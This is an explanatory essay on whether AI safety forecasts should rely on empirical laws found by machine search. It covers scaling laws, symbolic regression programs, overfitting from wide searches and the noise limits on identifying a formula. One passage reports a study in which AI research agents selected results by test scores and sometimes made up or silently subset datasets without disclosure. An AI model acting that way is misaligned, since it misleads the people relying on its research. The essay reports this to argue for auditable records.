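# Whether safety forecasts should rely on empirical laws found by machine search

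## What a machine-found law is and why a safety forecast might use one

An empirical law is a formula that describes a regularity in data but isn't derived from theory. For most of the history of science, people found these formulas by hand. They guessed the form of an equation, fitted its constants and compared the result with measurements. A program can now test far more forms than a person would try, and the formula it returns is a machine-found law. AI developers already use formulas fitted to small models to predict the performance of much larger ones, so they could easily use machine-found laws in the same way, including to forecast when a model might become dangerous. However, a formula can fit all the existing data and still give a wrong prediction for a new case.

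### A law that held and a law that broke

Glowing hydrogen emits light at a few sharp wavelengths, which physicists call spectral lines. In 1885 Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, had exact measurements of four of these lines and no theory of what produced them. All four turned out to be simple fractions of one number, 3645.6 (in ten-millionths of a millimetre): 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 of it. The fractions look irregular until one multiplies the top and bottom of 4/3 and 9/8 by four. They then read 9/5, 16/12, 25/21 and 36/32, where every top is a square and every bottom is four less than its top. So the wavelength is

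$$\lambda = h\,\frac{m^2}{m^2-4}, \qquad m = 3, 4, 5, 6$$

with h = 3645.6. The formula missed the measurements by at most one part in 40,000. Its shape, before anyone puts numbers to its constants, is its functional form. The number h is a fitted constant, which Balmer took from the data.

Setting m = 7 gives a fifth line at 3969.65. Balmer knew of no such line and wondered whether the formula had stopped applying. A professor in Basel then told him that the spectroscopist Vogel had measured it at 3969 and that several more ultraviolet lines also matched closely. Balmer still would not vouch for lines farther along the series, which "can only be determined by observation". In a second note, *Zweite Notiz über die Spectrallinien des Wasserstoffs*, he reported further matches from the light of white stars, with a small discrepancy that grew along the series. Later investigators found that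 the formula covers the whole series with a slight change to h, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johann Jakob Balmer* (2008). Nobody knew why the formula worked until Niels Bohr derived it from theory in 1913, almost three decades after Balmer found it.

The Titius–Bode rule, which two German astronomers publicised in 1766 and 1772, also began well. It gives the planets' distances from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, as 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.6, 2.8, 5.2, 10.0 and so on, with each step outward roughly doubling. The six known planets were close to six of these positions, and no known planet was at 2.8. Few people were impressed at first because, as Ashworth (2015) remarks in *Johann Bode*, it is not hard to match six numbers with some series. Then William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781 at 19.2, close to the rule's next term of 19.6, and in 1801 the asteroid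 Ceres was found in the gap at 2.77. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, is at 30.1, where the rule predicts 38.8.

The rule's prediction for Ceres was an interpolation, meaning it fell inside the range of the data used for fitting. Its predictions for Uranus and Neptune were extrapolations, which fell outside that range. The rule held for Uranus but was off by 29 percent for Neptune, so one success beyond the data was weak grounds for trusting the next prediction.

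Some of the difference between the two laws was visible before Neptune. Balmer matched four numbers almost perfectly with one fitted constant and some small whole numbers. The Titius–Bode rule was off by nearly 5 percent for Mars and Saturn, and it had more room for adjustment. In the version that Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, give,

$$r_i = 0.4 + 0.15 \times 2^i,$$

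Venus takes i = 1 and the Earth i = 2, but Mercury takes i = minus infinity, only because that value fits better. The philosopher Hegel took a rival number series from Plato's *Timaeus* that matched the known planets and had no planet at 2.8. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel*, he wanted to show that arbitrary number series do not reliably predict anything.

### The scaling law for language models

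Forecasts of AI performance rest on formulas of the same kind. A scaling law is an empirical law relating a model's loss or score to its size, its training data or the computation that went into it. To get the data, developers train a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing scale, and fit the formula to the results. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted sums of power laws, in which a quantity shrinks in proportion to some fixed power of scale. The form that became standard came from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

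$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments the model is trained on. E is the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes, and Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the inherent unpredictability of text. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from using a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on finite data. A and B set the sizes of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers still use this law with its five fitted constants. For example, *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) uses it as one of the targets that a cheaper set of experiments should recover.

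The best constants for a worked example come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which refitted the law to 240 data points read off a published chart. They are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The table applies them to Gopher and to Chinchilla, a smaller model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained with roughly the same computation to test their law.

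| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | E | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.8172 | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |

A loss of 1.974 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 percent, as a geometric average. The gap between the two models is small relative to their total loss because most of that loss is the floor. Above the floor, Chinchilla's loss is about 14 percent lower than Gopher's. The formula also ranks the models correctly, since Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks.

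Both rows are extrapolations. The fit used models with at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla has more than four times as many parameters and was trained on nearly three times as many tokens. Most forecasts extrapolate like this, because people rarely need a formula for a model they could cheaply train and measure.

### Two uses

One use of a scaling law is to decide how large a model to train (N), and on how much data (D), with a given computing budget. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed budget a larger model means less data. The loss is lowest where a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. At that point, making the model slightly larger lowers the loss by as much as the resulting cut in data raises it. The two sides are both 0.028 for Chinchilla, but 0.017 and 0.048 for Gopher, which means that Gopher was too large for its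 data.

The other use is forecasting when a model will cross a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards. The forecaster picks a level of loss, uses the curve to find the computation needed to reach it, and then estimates when someone will have that much computation. Relating loss to a dangerous ability is a further step with its own problems. Even the loss calculation is sensitive to error, because the curve is so flat at large scale that a small error in predicted loss produces a large error in the computation needed.

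Two fits of the standard law can share a functional form and give similar losses for one model, yet differ widely on how much computation it takes to reach a given loss. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the constants Hoffmann and colleagues originally published were off, mainly because the fitting program had stopped too early. For Chinchilla, the original constants, before rounding, give a loss of 1.921, within 3 percent of the corrected figure. But suppose developers train on 20 tokens per parameter, and take a loss of 1.90 as an arbitrary threshold. With the original constants, the curve crosses it at about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. With the corrected ones, it crosses at about 2.1 × 10^25, some 19 times as many. The correction also changed the recommended amount of training data from around 70 tokens per parameter to around 20.

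Mistakes have different consequences in the two uses. A bad plan wastes computation, and the developer can see the shortfall when the run ends. A forecast that predicts a threshold will be crossed later than it is can leave a dangerous model without its safeguards, and the developer may not discover the error until that model exists.

### When a program picks the form

Hoffmann and colleagues had an argument for the form of their law before they fitted it. They split the loss into an unavoidable part, a part due to limited model size and a part due to limited training, and gave each its own term. Theoretical results suggested exponents of about one half for simpler cases, and the fitted values were 0.34 and 0.28. A person proposed the form, and a poor fit would have counted against it.

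Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data, choosing both its form and its constants. Because the program tries many candidates and keeps the ones that fit, a good fit is expected, and it is much weaker evidence than the same fit would be for a form fixed in advance. The evidence has to come from held-out data, which neither the search nor the fitting has used.

The distinction between laws found by people and laws found by machine is not entirely sharp, since Balmer also tried fractions until a pattern appeared. But he had one pattern and four very precise measurements, while a program may have tried an enormous number of candidates, and how many it tried is part of the evidence.

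The best argument for search is that people choose a law's form partly out of habit. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, surveyed over 50 studies and found that power laws are the most common form, though they do not carry over to every architecture and training strategy. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, point out that studies differ in their equation, training setup and optimisation method, and that each of these can change the conclusions.

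People can also overlook a simple form for years. In the standard law, size and data act independently: the benefit of extra parameters is the same however much data the model sees. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated the interaction directly from a grid of training runs, which varied both size and data, and found that it is not zero. Their remedy is one more exponent, k, around the sum of the two penalties:

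$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}\right)^{k}$$

With k = 1 this is the standard law. Fits to that grid and to a second one put k between 0.31 and 0.45. On the first grid, the average error for models larger than those in the fit fell from 1.48 percent with the standard law to 0.47 percent with the new form. The standard law had looked fine by the usual test, with an R-squared of 0.99 inside the range (R-squared is the share of variation a formula accounts for, and 1 is perfect). Ten times beyond the data, the two forms recommended tokens per parameter that differed about tenfold.

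A program allowed to add an exponent could plausibly have found this form early. Videau and colleagues note that a 2025 paper on distillation, the training of a small model on a larger one's outputs, had already used the form and mentioned its better fit in a footnote.

The improvement in this example was uneven. For the runs farthest outside the range in both size and data, the error fell from 5.17 to 0.70 percent on one grid, but that grid had only three such runs. On the other grid, which had seven, it fell only from 2.46 to 2.31 percent. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the extra exponent made little difference. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original method under a range of perturbations and found its recommendations for allocating computation robust. A better formula also doesn't correct mistakes elsewhere in the work. For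 a tenfold increase in computation, Kaplan and colleagues had advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues advised scaling both by about 3.2. Videau and colleagues report that later work traced the disagreement to matters such as how to count parameters and tune the optimiser. A search over formulas using the same data would have had the same problems.

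The main argument against machine search is that trying more formulas makes it more likely that at least one wrong formula will pass a test by luck. If each wrong formula has a 1 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent among 100 independent wrong formulas and close to 100 percent among 1,000. Formulas in a real search resemble one another, so they amount to fewer independent tries, but that number still grows as the search widens.

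The Titius–Bode rule shows how this works when people do the searching. Hayes and Tremaine generated thousands of random nine-planet systems and fitted each with the general form a + bc^i. When they required neighbouring planets to be far enough apart for stable orbits, the random systems fitted about as well as the real one. They then allowed every system the exceptions that astronomers had made for ours, one empty slot and up to three ignored planets, which gave 260 attempts per system. With these exceptions, the Solar System fitted better than the random systems by a factor of ten or more. Hayes and Tremaine attributed this to astronomers having designed the exceptions to make the Solar System fit.

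*Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023) reports a result more favorable to the rule, which fit 32 real planetary systems much better than 4,000 random ones. However, the random systems did not have to pass a stability test, which makes them an easier baseline to beat, and they still reached an average R-squared of about 0.90.

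## How the search produces a formula and what record it should leave

The strength of a good fit as evidence depends partly on how many formulas the program tried, which depends on how the search works. PySR, a free program for symbolic regression, is a good example because Cranmer (2023) published its full algorithm and settings in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*.

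### Evolving a formula

PySR stores each formula as an expression tree, with operators such as + and ÷ at the branching points and variables and constants at the tips. Each operator, variable or constant is a node, so c/m has three nodes. PySR measures a formula's complexity by its number of nodes unless the user sets another measure.

The search begins with several populations of random formulas. Within each population it repeats a short cycle:

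1. PySR draws 12 formulas at random and compares them. The best one wins with a probability of 0.9. If it loses, the next best gets the same chance, and so on down.
2. It copies the winner and mutates the copy. A mutation can change a constant, swap one operator for another, add a node, cut off a branch or start a new tree.
3. About one time in a hundred it does a crossover instead, which means taking two winners and swapping a random branch of one for a random branch of the other.
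4. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population. Replacing the oldest, and not the worst, keeps the population from settling on one shape too early.

PySR can keep a mutation that worsens the fit, especially early in a round, because the search often has to go through worse formulas to reach a good one. After many cycles, PySR simplifies the formulas, fits their constants with a standard optimiser and moves some formulas between populations. With the settings in Cranmer's paper, 40 populations each go through 300,000 cycles, for a total of 12 million per round.

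Balmer's hydrogen lines are a small enough problem to work through by hand. Rounded to whole numbers, the wavelengths are 6562, 4861, 4340 and 4101 for m = 3, 4, 5 and 6. Suppose the program may use m, constants and the four operations of arithmetic, and that c/m has just won a comparison. A mutation adds a constant, which gives c/m + d. Another subtracts a constant from m, which gives c/(m − e) + d. Then a crossover replaces m with m × m from another formula, which gives c/(m × m − e) + d.

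The table starts with a bare constant for comparison, then shows these formulas with their best constants. The error is the root mean square over the four lines. The last column gives each one's prediction for the fifth line, which Vogel measured at 3969.

| Nodes | Formula | Error | Prediction for m = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4966 | 962 | 4966 |
| 3 | 20,523/m | 409 | 2932 |
| 5 | 14,995/m + 1405 | 196 | 3547 |
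| 7 | 2739/(m − 2.137) + 3389 | 3.3 | 3952 |
| 9 | 14,600/(m × m − 3.995) + 3645 | 0.04 | 3969 |

The nine-node formula is Balmer's law rearranged. Replacing 3.995 with 4 and 14,600 with 4 × 3645 simplifies it to 3645 × m²/(m² − 4). The seven-node formula is wrong, but with three constants to fit four points, it matches them all to within 0.2 percent. The fifth line is enough to show the error, and for very large m the formula tends to 3389, while Balmer's law tends to 3646.

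The example refits the constants after every change, whereas PySR refits them only at the end of a batch. A search that never refitted would probably discard the new formula produced by the crossover, because with the old constants it puts the first line at 3788 instead of 6562.

Longer formulas can nearly always fit better, so the search also needs a penalty on complexity. The traditional penalty adds a fixed amount to the error for each node. In the example, adding 1 per node gives the nine-node formula the lower total (9.0 against 10.3), but adding 2 gives the wrong seven-node formula the lower total (17.3 against 18.0). PySR instead uses an adaptive penalty, which multiplies a formula's error by a factor that grows with the number of recent formulas of the same complexity. This keeps the search exploring short and long formulas in roughly equal numbers. At the end, PySR returns a list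 much like the table, with the most accurate formula it found at each complexity.

Cranmer tested PySR and five other programs on nine laws that scientists had first found empirically, with five runs per law. A law counted as recovered if the right formula appeared anywhere on the final list. PySR recovered seven of the nine in every run, including the Titius–Bode rule, whose predictions later failed. It never found the other two. One of these was the Rydberg formula, which generalises Balmer's and has held up, and the other programs missed it too. Whether a program can find a formula is therefore a separate question from whether the formula is true.

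### Adding a language model

PySR mutates formulas without regard to what the variables mean, so it is as likely to try the sine of a mass as the sine of an angle. *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues, 2024) introduces LaSR, which adds a language model to PySR. In a small share of steps, typically 1 percent, the language model proposes the new formula instead of random mutation or crossover. Its prompt contains the variable names, the permitted operators and a few "concepts", which are short statements about what good formulas for the problem look like.

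The model also writes the concepts. After each round, LaSR gives it some of the best and worst formulas so far and prompts it to describe what distinguishes them. In a search for the electric field of a dipole, one early concept was that good formulas contained functions such as sine. The model then combines older concepts into new ones, and LaSR keeps all of these because it has no way to score them. Grayeli and colleagues warn that a concept may help the search only because of a quirk of the model or the data, and could then mislead a scientist who reads it.

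Grayeli and colleagues' main test used 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, with a little noise added to the data. LaSR recovered 72 exactly and PySR recovered 59. The 72 matches the last stage of a cascade, in which they ran four settings in turn, each only on the equations that the earlier ones had failed to recover. The first setting alone recovered 67, though the paper's introduction gives 66. PySR gained nothing from the same cascade, and recovered only three more equations when given up to ten hours for each. The language model therefore helped, but 67 against 59 is a fairer measure of how much.

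Methods have improved since, but their scores on Feynman equations are hard to compare because they use different sets. *SymbolicLM* (2026) uses 119 equations, while *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 74, having dropped those with too few samples. *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has one language model propose, diagnose, simplify and check formulas, was compared directly with LaSR on LLM-SRBench. The designers of this newer benchmark altered or invented the problems so that models could not simply remember the answers. A task counted as a success if the formula's predictions came within 1 percent of the truth after the worst 5 percent of predictions were discarded. With the same small model behind both systems, the average success rate over four sciences was 48 percent for A-SR and 12 percent for LaSR.

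Those figures average performance on the training and validation data, and they measure how accurately a formula predicts, which it can do without being the correct one. On the same benchmark, *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that the methods it compared recovered the correct formula in under 10% of cases. For a forecast that has to extrapolate, this low recovery rate matters more than the gains in accuracy.

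Xie and colleagues compared having the language model write the formulas, decide which formulas survive, or only set the bounds of the search, such as the variables and operators to use. Having it only set the bounds worked best overall. When the model chose the survivors, results varied more from run to run and were surprisingly poor on one standard oscillator equation. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty in distinguishing small numerical differences between similar formulas.

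### From BACON to AI Feynman

Programs have searched for laws since the 1970s. BACON, which Pat Langley introduced in 1977, used rules of thumb to rediscover simple physical laws from idealised data. Genetic algorithms, which include PySR, later allowed a freer search. Eureqa made the method practical for noisy data. It grew out of work that Schmidt and Lipson (2009) described in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*. They filmed oscillators and pendulums, and their program returned equations for energy and motion. It found the exact energy law for the double pendulum, whose movement can be chaotic. They wrote that it did this "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

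Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, disputed that claim. Eureqa's scoring rule compared how fast one variable changes relative to another in the data, dx/dy, with the ratio that a candidate formula f implies. For systems with more than two variables, the published rule calculated the implied ratio as

$$\frac{\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial y}+\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x}\dfrac{dx}{dy}}{\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x}+\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial y}\dfrac{dy}{dx}}$$

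The numerator of this fraction is the denominator times dx/dy, so the fraction equals dx/dy whatever f is. Every formula, right or wrong, therefore gets the same perfect score, and a search using this rule would have had no basis for choosing among them.

Hillar and Sommer then worked out which scoring rule had probably produced the results. Their candidate rule rewards a formula for satisfying a consequence of Hamilton's equations, a standard statement of the laws of mechanics. With one sign reversed, it rewards a formula for obeying Newton's second law in certain systems. If they are right, the program found physical laws because its scoring rule already contained physics. The journal *Science* rejected their comment. They had posted an earlier version in 2009 as *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*. Its bibliography entry points to a rebuttal by Schmidt.

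The algebra is correct and easy to check. The reconstruction of the actual rule is a well-argued guess. It gains some support because the reconstructed rule would fail to find the double pendulum's Lagrangian, an equation that Schmidt and Lipson also failed to find. Even if the guess is right, a reader of the published paper could not have known what the search was rewarding, which is a good reason to ask for the scoring rule as code.

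Udrescu and Tegmark's *AI Feynman* (2019) called Eureqa's algorithm by far the most successful up to then and tried to improve on it by using neural networks to look for hidden structure in the data. The paper's equations became the Feynman benchmark. Cranmer points out that the benchmark lists the physical constants along with each equation, although the original discoverers had to find the constants too.

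### Where people make the choices

Schmidt and Lipson acknowledged how much the variables they supplied could steer their program. When given only positions, it returned the equation of the circle on which a pendulum moves. With velocities it returned energy laws, and with accelerations, Newton's second law. The range of the data also affected the result. When the data covered only fast, chaotic swings of a double pendulum, the program returned conservation of angular momentum, which is only roughly true of that system and only at high speed. It found the exact energy law once the data included slow swings. A scaling ladder with only small models could mislead a search in the same way.

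When a language model takes part in the search, the variable names are also an input. LaSR did substantially worse when Grayeli and colleagues removed the names, since a name like θ suggests an angle and therefore trigonometric functions.

The permitted operations and the size limit determine which formulas the search can find. Without sine and cosine, Schmidt and Lipson's program returned a polynomial that approximates the cosine near zero. The standard scaling law has 13 nodes, and Videau and colleagues' more accurate version has 15. A user who capped formulas at 13 nodes, perhaps to keep them simple, would get the standard law or something like it and miss the more accurate one.

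The scoring rule contains assumptions even when it includes no physics. Minimising the average squared error, for example, means assuming that every measurement has the same bell-shaped noise. If a series of models of increasing size has many small models and only a few large ones, it also gives the small ones more total weight, though the large ones are closer to the systems being forecast.

Someone also has to decide when to stop the search. A fixed limit is easy to report, but if a person watches the list and stops when an attractive formula appears, nobody else can tell.

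Finally, someone has to pick one formula from the list. Schmidt and Lipson's program gave them about ten equations per system, and they chose by hand, looking for the point where accuracy jumps and then levels off. In all their experiments, the formula at that point was an exact law. But Cranmer calls the rules that programs use for this choice "somewhat arbitrary", because different rules can pick different formulas. In the Balmer table, the largest absolute drop in error comes at three nodes, where the formula is useless, and the largest proportional drop comes at nine. If the person choosing also looks at each formula's error on held-out data, that data can't serve as the final test, because it helped select the formula.

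### What the record should contain

An AI agent that runs a whole study can make all these choices itself, and the finished paper may not mention them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training data. When choosing which experiments to report, both systems used an internal reward that included test scores, and they favoured experiments that did well on the test even when training or validation results were weak. Neither system trained on the test data. Both sometimes made up datasets or used only part of the data supplied, without disclosing this in the paper.

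Luo and colleagues then had a language model audit the studies for such faults. It judged correctly 51 percent of the time, about chance, when given only the paper, and 74 percent when also given the logs and code. Agents have become much more capable since 2025, but that doesn't remove this fault, because an agent that can see test scores and gains from good ones still has a reason to select on them.

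Selective reporting can happen without an AI agent or bad faith. In Cranmer's tests, one program found Newton's law of gravitation in one run out of five, and another found the Titius–Bode rule in three out of five. Reporting only the successful runs would make either search look reliable. Excluding test problems can have as large an effect. To show that LaSR did not depend on remembered equations, Grayeli and colleagues compared it with PySR on 41 invented ones. LaSR's average R-squared was 0.913, and PySR's was 0.070. Their appendix discloses that they had kept these 41 because PySR did badly on them, which lets readers see that the comparison favoured LaSR from the start.

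A reviewer should therefore ask for the following before relying on a machine-found law.

| Item | What to hand over | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Every measurement, with a reason for each exclusion | Whether the exclusions favoured the formula |
| Search settings | Variables and their names, permitted operations, size limit, and the scoring rule as code | Which formulas the search could not have found |
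| Amount of search | Candidates per run, number of runs, and the stopping rule with the date someone set it | How easily luck could have produced the fit |
| Random seeds | The seed and software version for every run, including failures | Whether the same formula comes back |
| Rejected formulas | The full final list from each run, and the rule for choosing from it | Whether a close rival gives a different forecast |
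| Language model, if any | Model version, prompts and replies | Whether a hint supplied the answer |
| Access to test data | Each occasion on which a person or program saw the data or a score computed from it | Whether the held-out data is still held out |

The count of candidates needs some care, because the length of the final list doesn't show how many the search tried. At the settings Grayeli and colleagues used for the Feynman equations, LaSR makes around 60,000 changes per round for 40 rounds, or about 2.4 million for a single equation. That total overstates the number of independent tries, but it gives a reviewer a starting point. The same seed may not reproduce a run exactly, because PySR's populations run in parallel and finish at different speeds, so several fresh runs are a better check than one replay.

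Most of this record is easy to collect because the search program already generates it. When Zhao and colleagues keep full logs, A-SR stores each formula along with its score, whether it was valid, how it failed and what the language model had seen beforehand. They use these logs to train better models, and an auditor could use the same files. Access to the test data is harder to record, because the program can't log what its user looks at elsewhere. For an important forecast, the developer could give the final test data to someone outside the project, who would release it only after the formula and its constants are fixed.

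## Checking whether the data can identify a formula at all

A complete record shows how a program arrived at a formula, but not whether the data held enough information to find the right one. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) found that above a certain level of noise, no search method can recover the true formula, because a simpler wrong one describes the same data more briefly. A reviewer can check whether the data are too noisy before looking at the formula.

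### Description length

Suppose someone has to send a table of measurements to a colleague. They could send every number, or a formula with its constants and the small errors left over, from which the colleague can rebuild the table. The size of this second message is the formula's description length. A more complicated formula takes longer to write down, so it is worth using only if it shortens the list of errors by more than the length it adds. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Each extra nat makes a formula less probable by a factor of 2.7, so a 7-nat difference means odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favor of the formula with the shorter description length.

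Minimum description length puts accuracy and complexity in the same unit. In the Balmer example, a penalty of 1 per node led to the right formula and a penalty of 2 led to the wrong one, with no principled way to choose between the penalties. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) instead calculates a formula's complexity as its number of nodes times the logarithm of the number of distinct symbols in it, plus an amount for each constant that increases with the precision needed to state it.

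A formula's description length still depends on the permitted symbols and on which formulas one considers plausible in advance. When Desmond searched for a formula describing a field in the very early universe, exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) had the shortest description. A different formula ranked first when he assigned shorter descriptions to formulas resembling those that physicists had already proposed. The assigned lengths are therefore assumptions, and they belong in the record with the scoring rule.

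### The noise limit

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues used synthetic data, so they knew the true formula behind each dataset. They took two formulas, generated between 25 and 400 points from each and added increasing amounts of noise. Their main example uses 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. For each dataset their program sampled many formulas, and they counted the true one as learnable if none of the others had a shorter description. At low noise the true formula was always learnable. Once the noise reached about 0.6, some datasets had a wrong formula with a shorter description, and above 2 nearly all did. At even higher noise, most of the sampled formulas were trivial, such as a constant.

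Their bound comes from comparing the true formula with a constant. Say the true formula has k constants and its structure takes D more nats to write down. With N data points, its extra constants cost another (k − 1)/2 × ln N nats. In return it explains the variance of the true curve, V, which shortens the list of errors by N/2 × ln(1 + V/s²) nats, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. The saving equals the cost when

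$$s = \sqrt{\frac{V}{e^{2D/N}\,N^{(k-1)/N}-1}}$$

and with any more noise than this, the constant wins. The table works this out for a formula with three constants and D = 10.

| Data points | Extra cost of the true formula (nats) | Saving needed per point (nats) | Noise limit, as a multiple of the curve's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.0 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 13.9 | 0.28 | 1.2 |
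| 200 | 15.3 | 0.08 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 17.6 | 0.009 | 7.5 |

The penalty barely grows with the number of data points, while the benefit grows in proportion to it. So in theory, enough data can overcome any finite amount of noise.

"No method" here means no method that uses only the data. If a theory made the true form as plausible in advance as a constant, D would be zero, and the limit with 20 points would rise from 0.61 to 1.7. This is a benefit of arguing for a form before fitting it, as Hoffmann and colleagues did for the standard scaling law.

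At noise levels well above the limit, the shortest formula still predicted new points about as well as the true formula would have, because noise dominated the error. But the new points came from the same range as the old ones, so this finding offers no reassurance about extrapolation.

### Rivals closer than a constant

Most scaling ladders would pass this test easily. An R-squared of 0.99, such as Videau and colleagues reported for the standard law, means the leftover error is about a tenth of the curve's standard deviation. That is far below 0.61, even with 20 models.

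However, a constant is the easiest wrong formula to rule out. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues note that their formula gives only an upper bound, since another wrong formula may score better than the true one at lower noise. The same algebra covers a wrong formula closer to the true one if V becomes the mean squared gap between their curves. Suppose this formula has the same number of constants, takes 2 nats less to write down, and typically differs from the true curve by 5 percent of the true curve's standard deviation. The noise limit then falls from 0.61 to 0.11 with 20 points, and from 2.5 to 0.35 with 200. A 20-model ladder with an R-squared of 0.99 would be right at the limit.

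Forecasts of AI capabilities already have this problem. The evaluator METR estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time, and fits an exponential to the results. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits the same data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, and argues that the data alone cannot rule out either curve. A sigmoid starts out almost identical to an exponential. That exponential is only 1 percent higher when the sigmoid has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, 11 percent higher at 10 percent of the ceiling, and twice as high at half the ceiling. To support the sigmoid, the paper therefore relies on a theory in which base models' abilities levelled off and improvements in reasoning kept the total growing for a while. Preferring either forecast requires a reason of this kind, which better curve-fitting software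 won't provide.

### How a narrow range hides the form

Two different curves can nearly coincide over a short stretch. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) gives a clear example from cosmology. Its program generates every formula up to a given size, so it can't miss one by bad luck. The test was whether it would pick out the Friedmann equation, the standard law for how fast the universe expands, from 1,590 supernovae. More than 30 formulas had shorter descriptions. The winner made the square of the expansion rate proportional to (1 + z)^(1 + z), where z is redshift, a measure of how far back in time one is looking. Expanding both formulas in powers of z shows why:

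$$\text{winner: } 1 + z + z^2 + 0.5z^3 + \dots \qquad \text{Friedmann: } 1 + 0.95z + 0.95z^2 + 0.32z^3$$

Most of the data lie below z = 1, where the first three terms make up most of each formula's value and are nearly equal for the winner and the Friedmann equation. At z = 3, the winner's value is about 12 times the Friedmann equation's. Desmond concludes that these data could not be expected to single out the Friedmann equation even if it had generated them, but does not conclude that the equation is wrong.

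A scaling ladder can mislead in the same way. The standard law, with the corrected constants and 20 training tokens per parameter, gives the losses of five models evenly spaced (in ratio) from 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters. A simpler but wrong law that has no floor, in which loss is a plain power of model size, fits those losses with an average error of 1.2 percent. If the five models run only from 400 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the average error drops to 0.27 percent, with an R-squared of 0.997. Yet for a model of Chinchilla's size, this second fit predicts a loss of 1.61, which is below both the standard law's prediction of 1.97 and its floor of 1.82.

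Cutting the range of model sizes from four doublings to two made the gap between the two laws about 4.3 times smaller. The number of models needed to tell the laws apart grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, according to the noise-limit formula, so a developer with the narrower range would need about 19 times as many. Adding a few models at the ends of the range is usually a better use of computation than adding many in the middle.

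Benchmarks for search programs can have narrow ranges too. Morales and Ekárt (2026), in *Exhaustive Canonical Skeletons Generation*, give the example of the law of gravitation in the Feynman set, where every coordinate of one mass lies between 1 and 2 and every coordinate of the other between 3 and 4. The distance between the masses varies only threefold, so the data don't show what happens when they are close together or far apart. Morales and Ekárt built 150 one-variable problems with a wider range, trained 13 search methods on the middle 90 percent of the data and tested them on the two ends. The methods could often approximate the middle, but on the medium and hard problems many did no better at the ends than guessing the average, and some did far worse. They had produced near-equal fits, formulas that match the observed data almost as well as the true one. Noise can't explain these failures,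 because none was added to the data.

### How often programs recover known formulas

A search can therefore fail because the data don't identify the formula, or because the program doesn't find a formula that the data do identify. The second kind of failure is common. In a test that Desmond describes, five widely used programs received 100,000 noiseless points from the standard bell curve, which takes seven nodes to write. Only Operon found the curve, and in an overcomplicated form. PySR missed it. The exhaustive search found it, but it handles only one variable and formulas of up to about ten nodes, so it can't check a search for the standard scaling law, which has two variables and 13 nodes.

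In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 1,000 formulas, which they keep secret so that nobody can tune a program to them. They ran each program with its default settings and counted a formula as recovered if the program's answer differed from it by at most a constant offset or factor. PySR recovered 29 percent, gplearn 5 percent, and the other three programs almost none.

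In a test on the Feynman equations, PySR recovered nearly all those with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. The standard scaling law has six operators, which falls between these ranges. PySR recovered fewer equations as noise increased and more as the number of data points grew. In a separate test, two programs searched for exp(x) − x³ from 100 points, and their success rate depended on which part of the curve the points covered.

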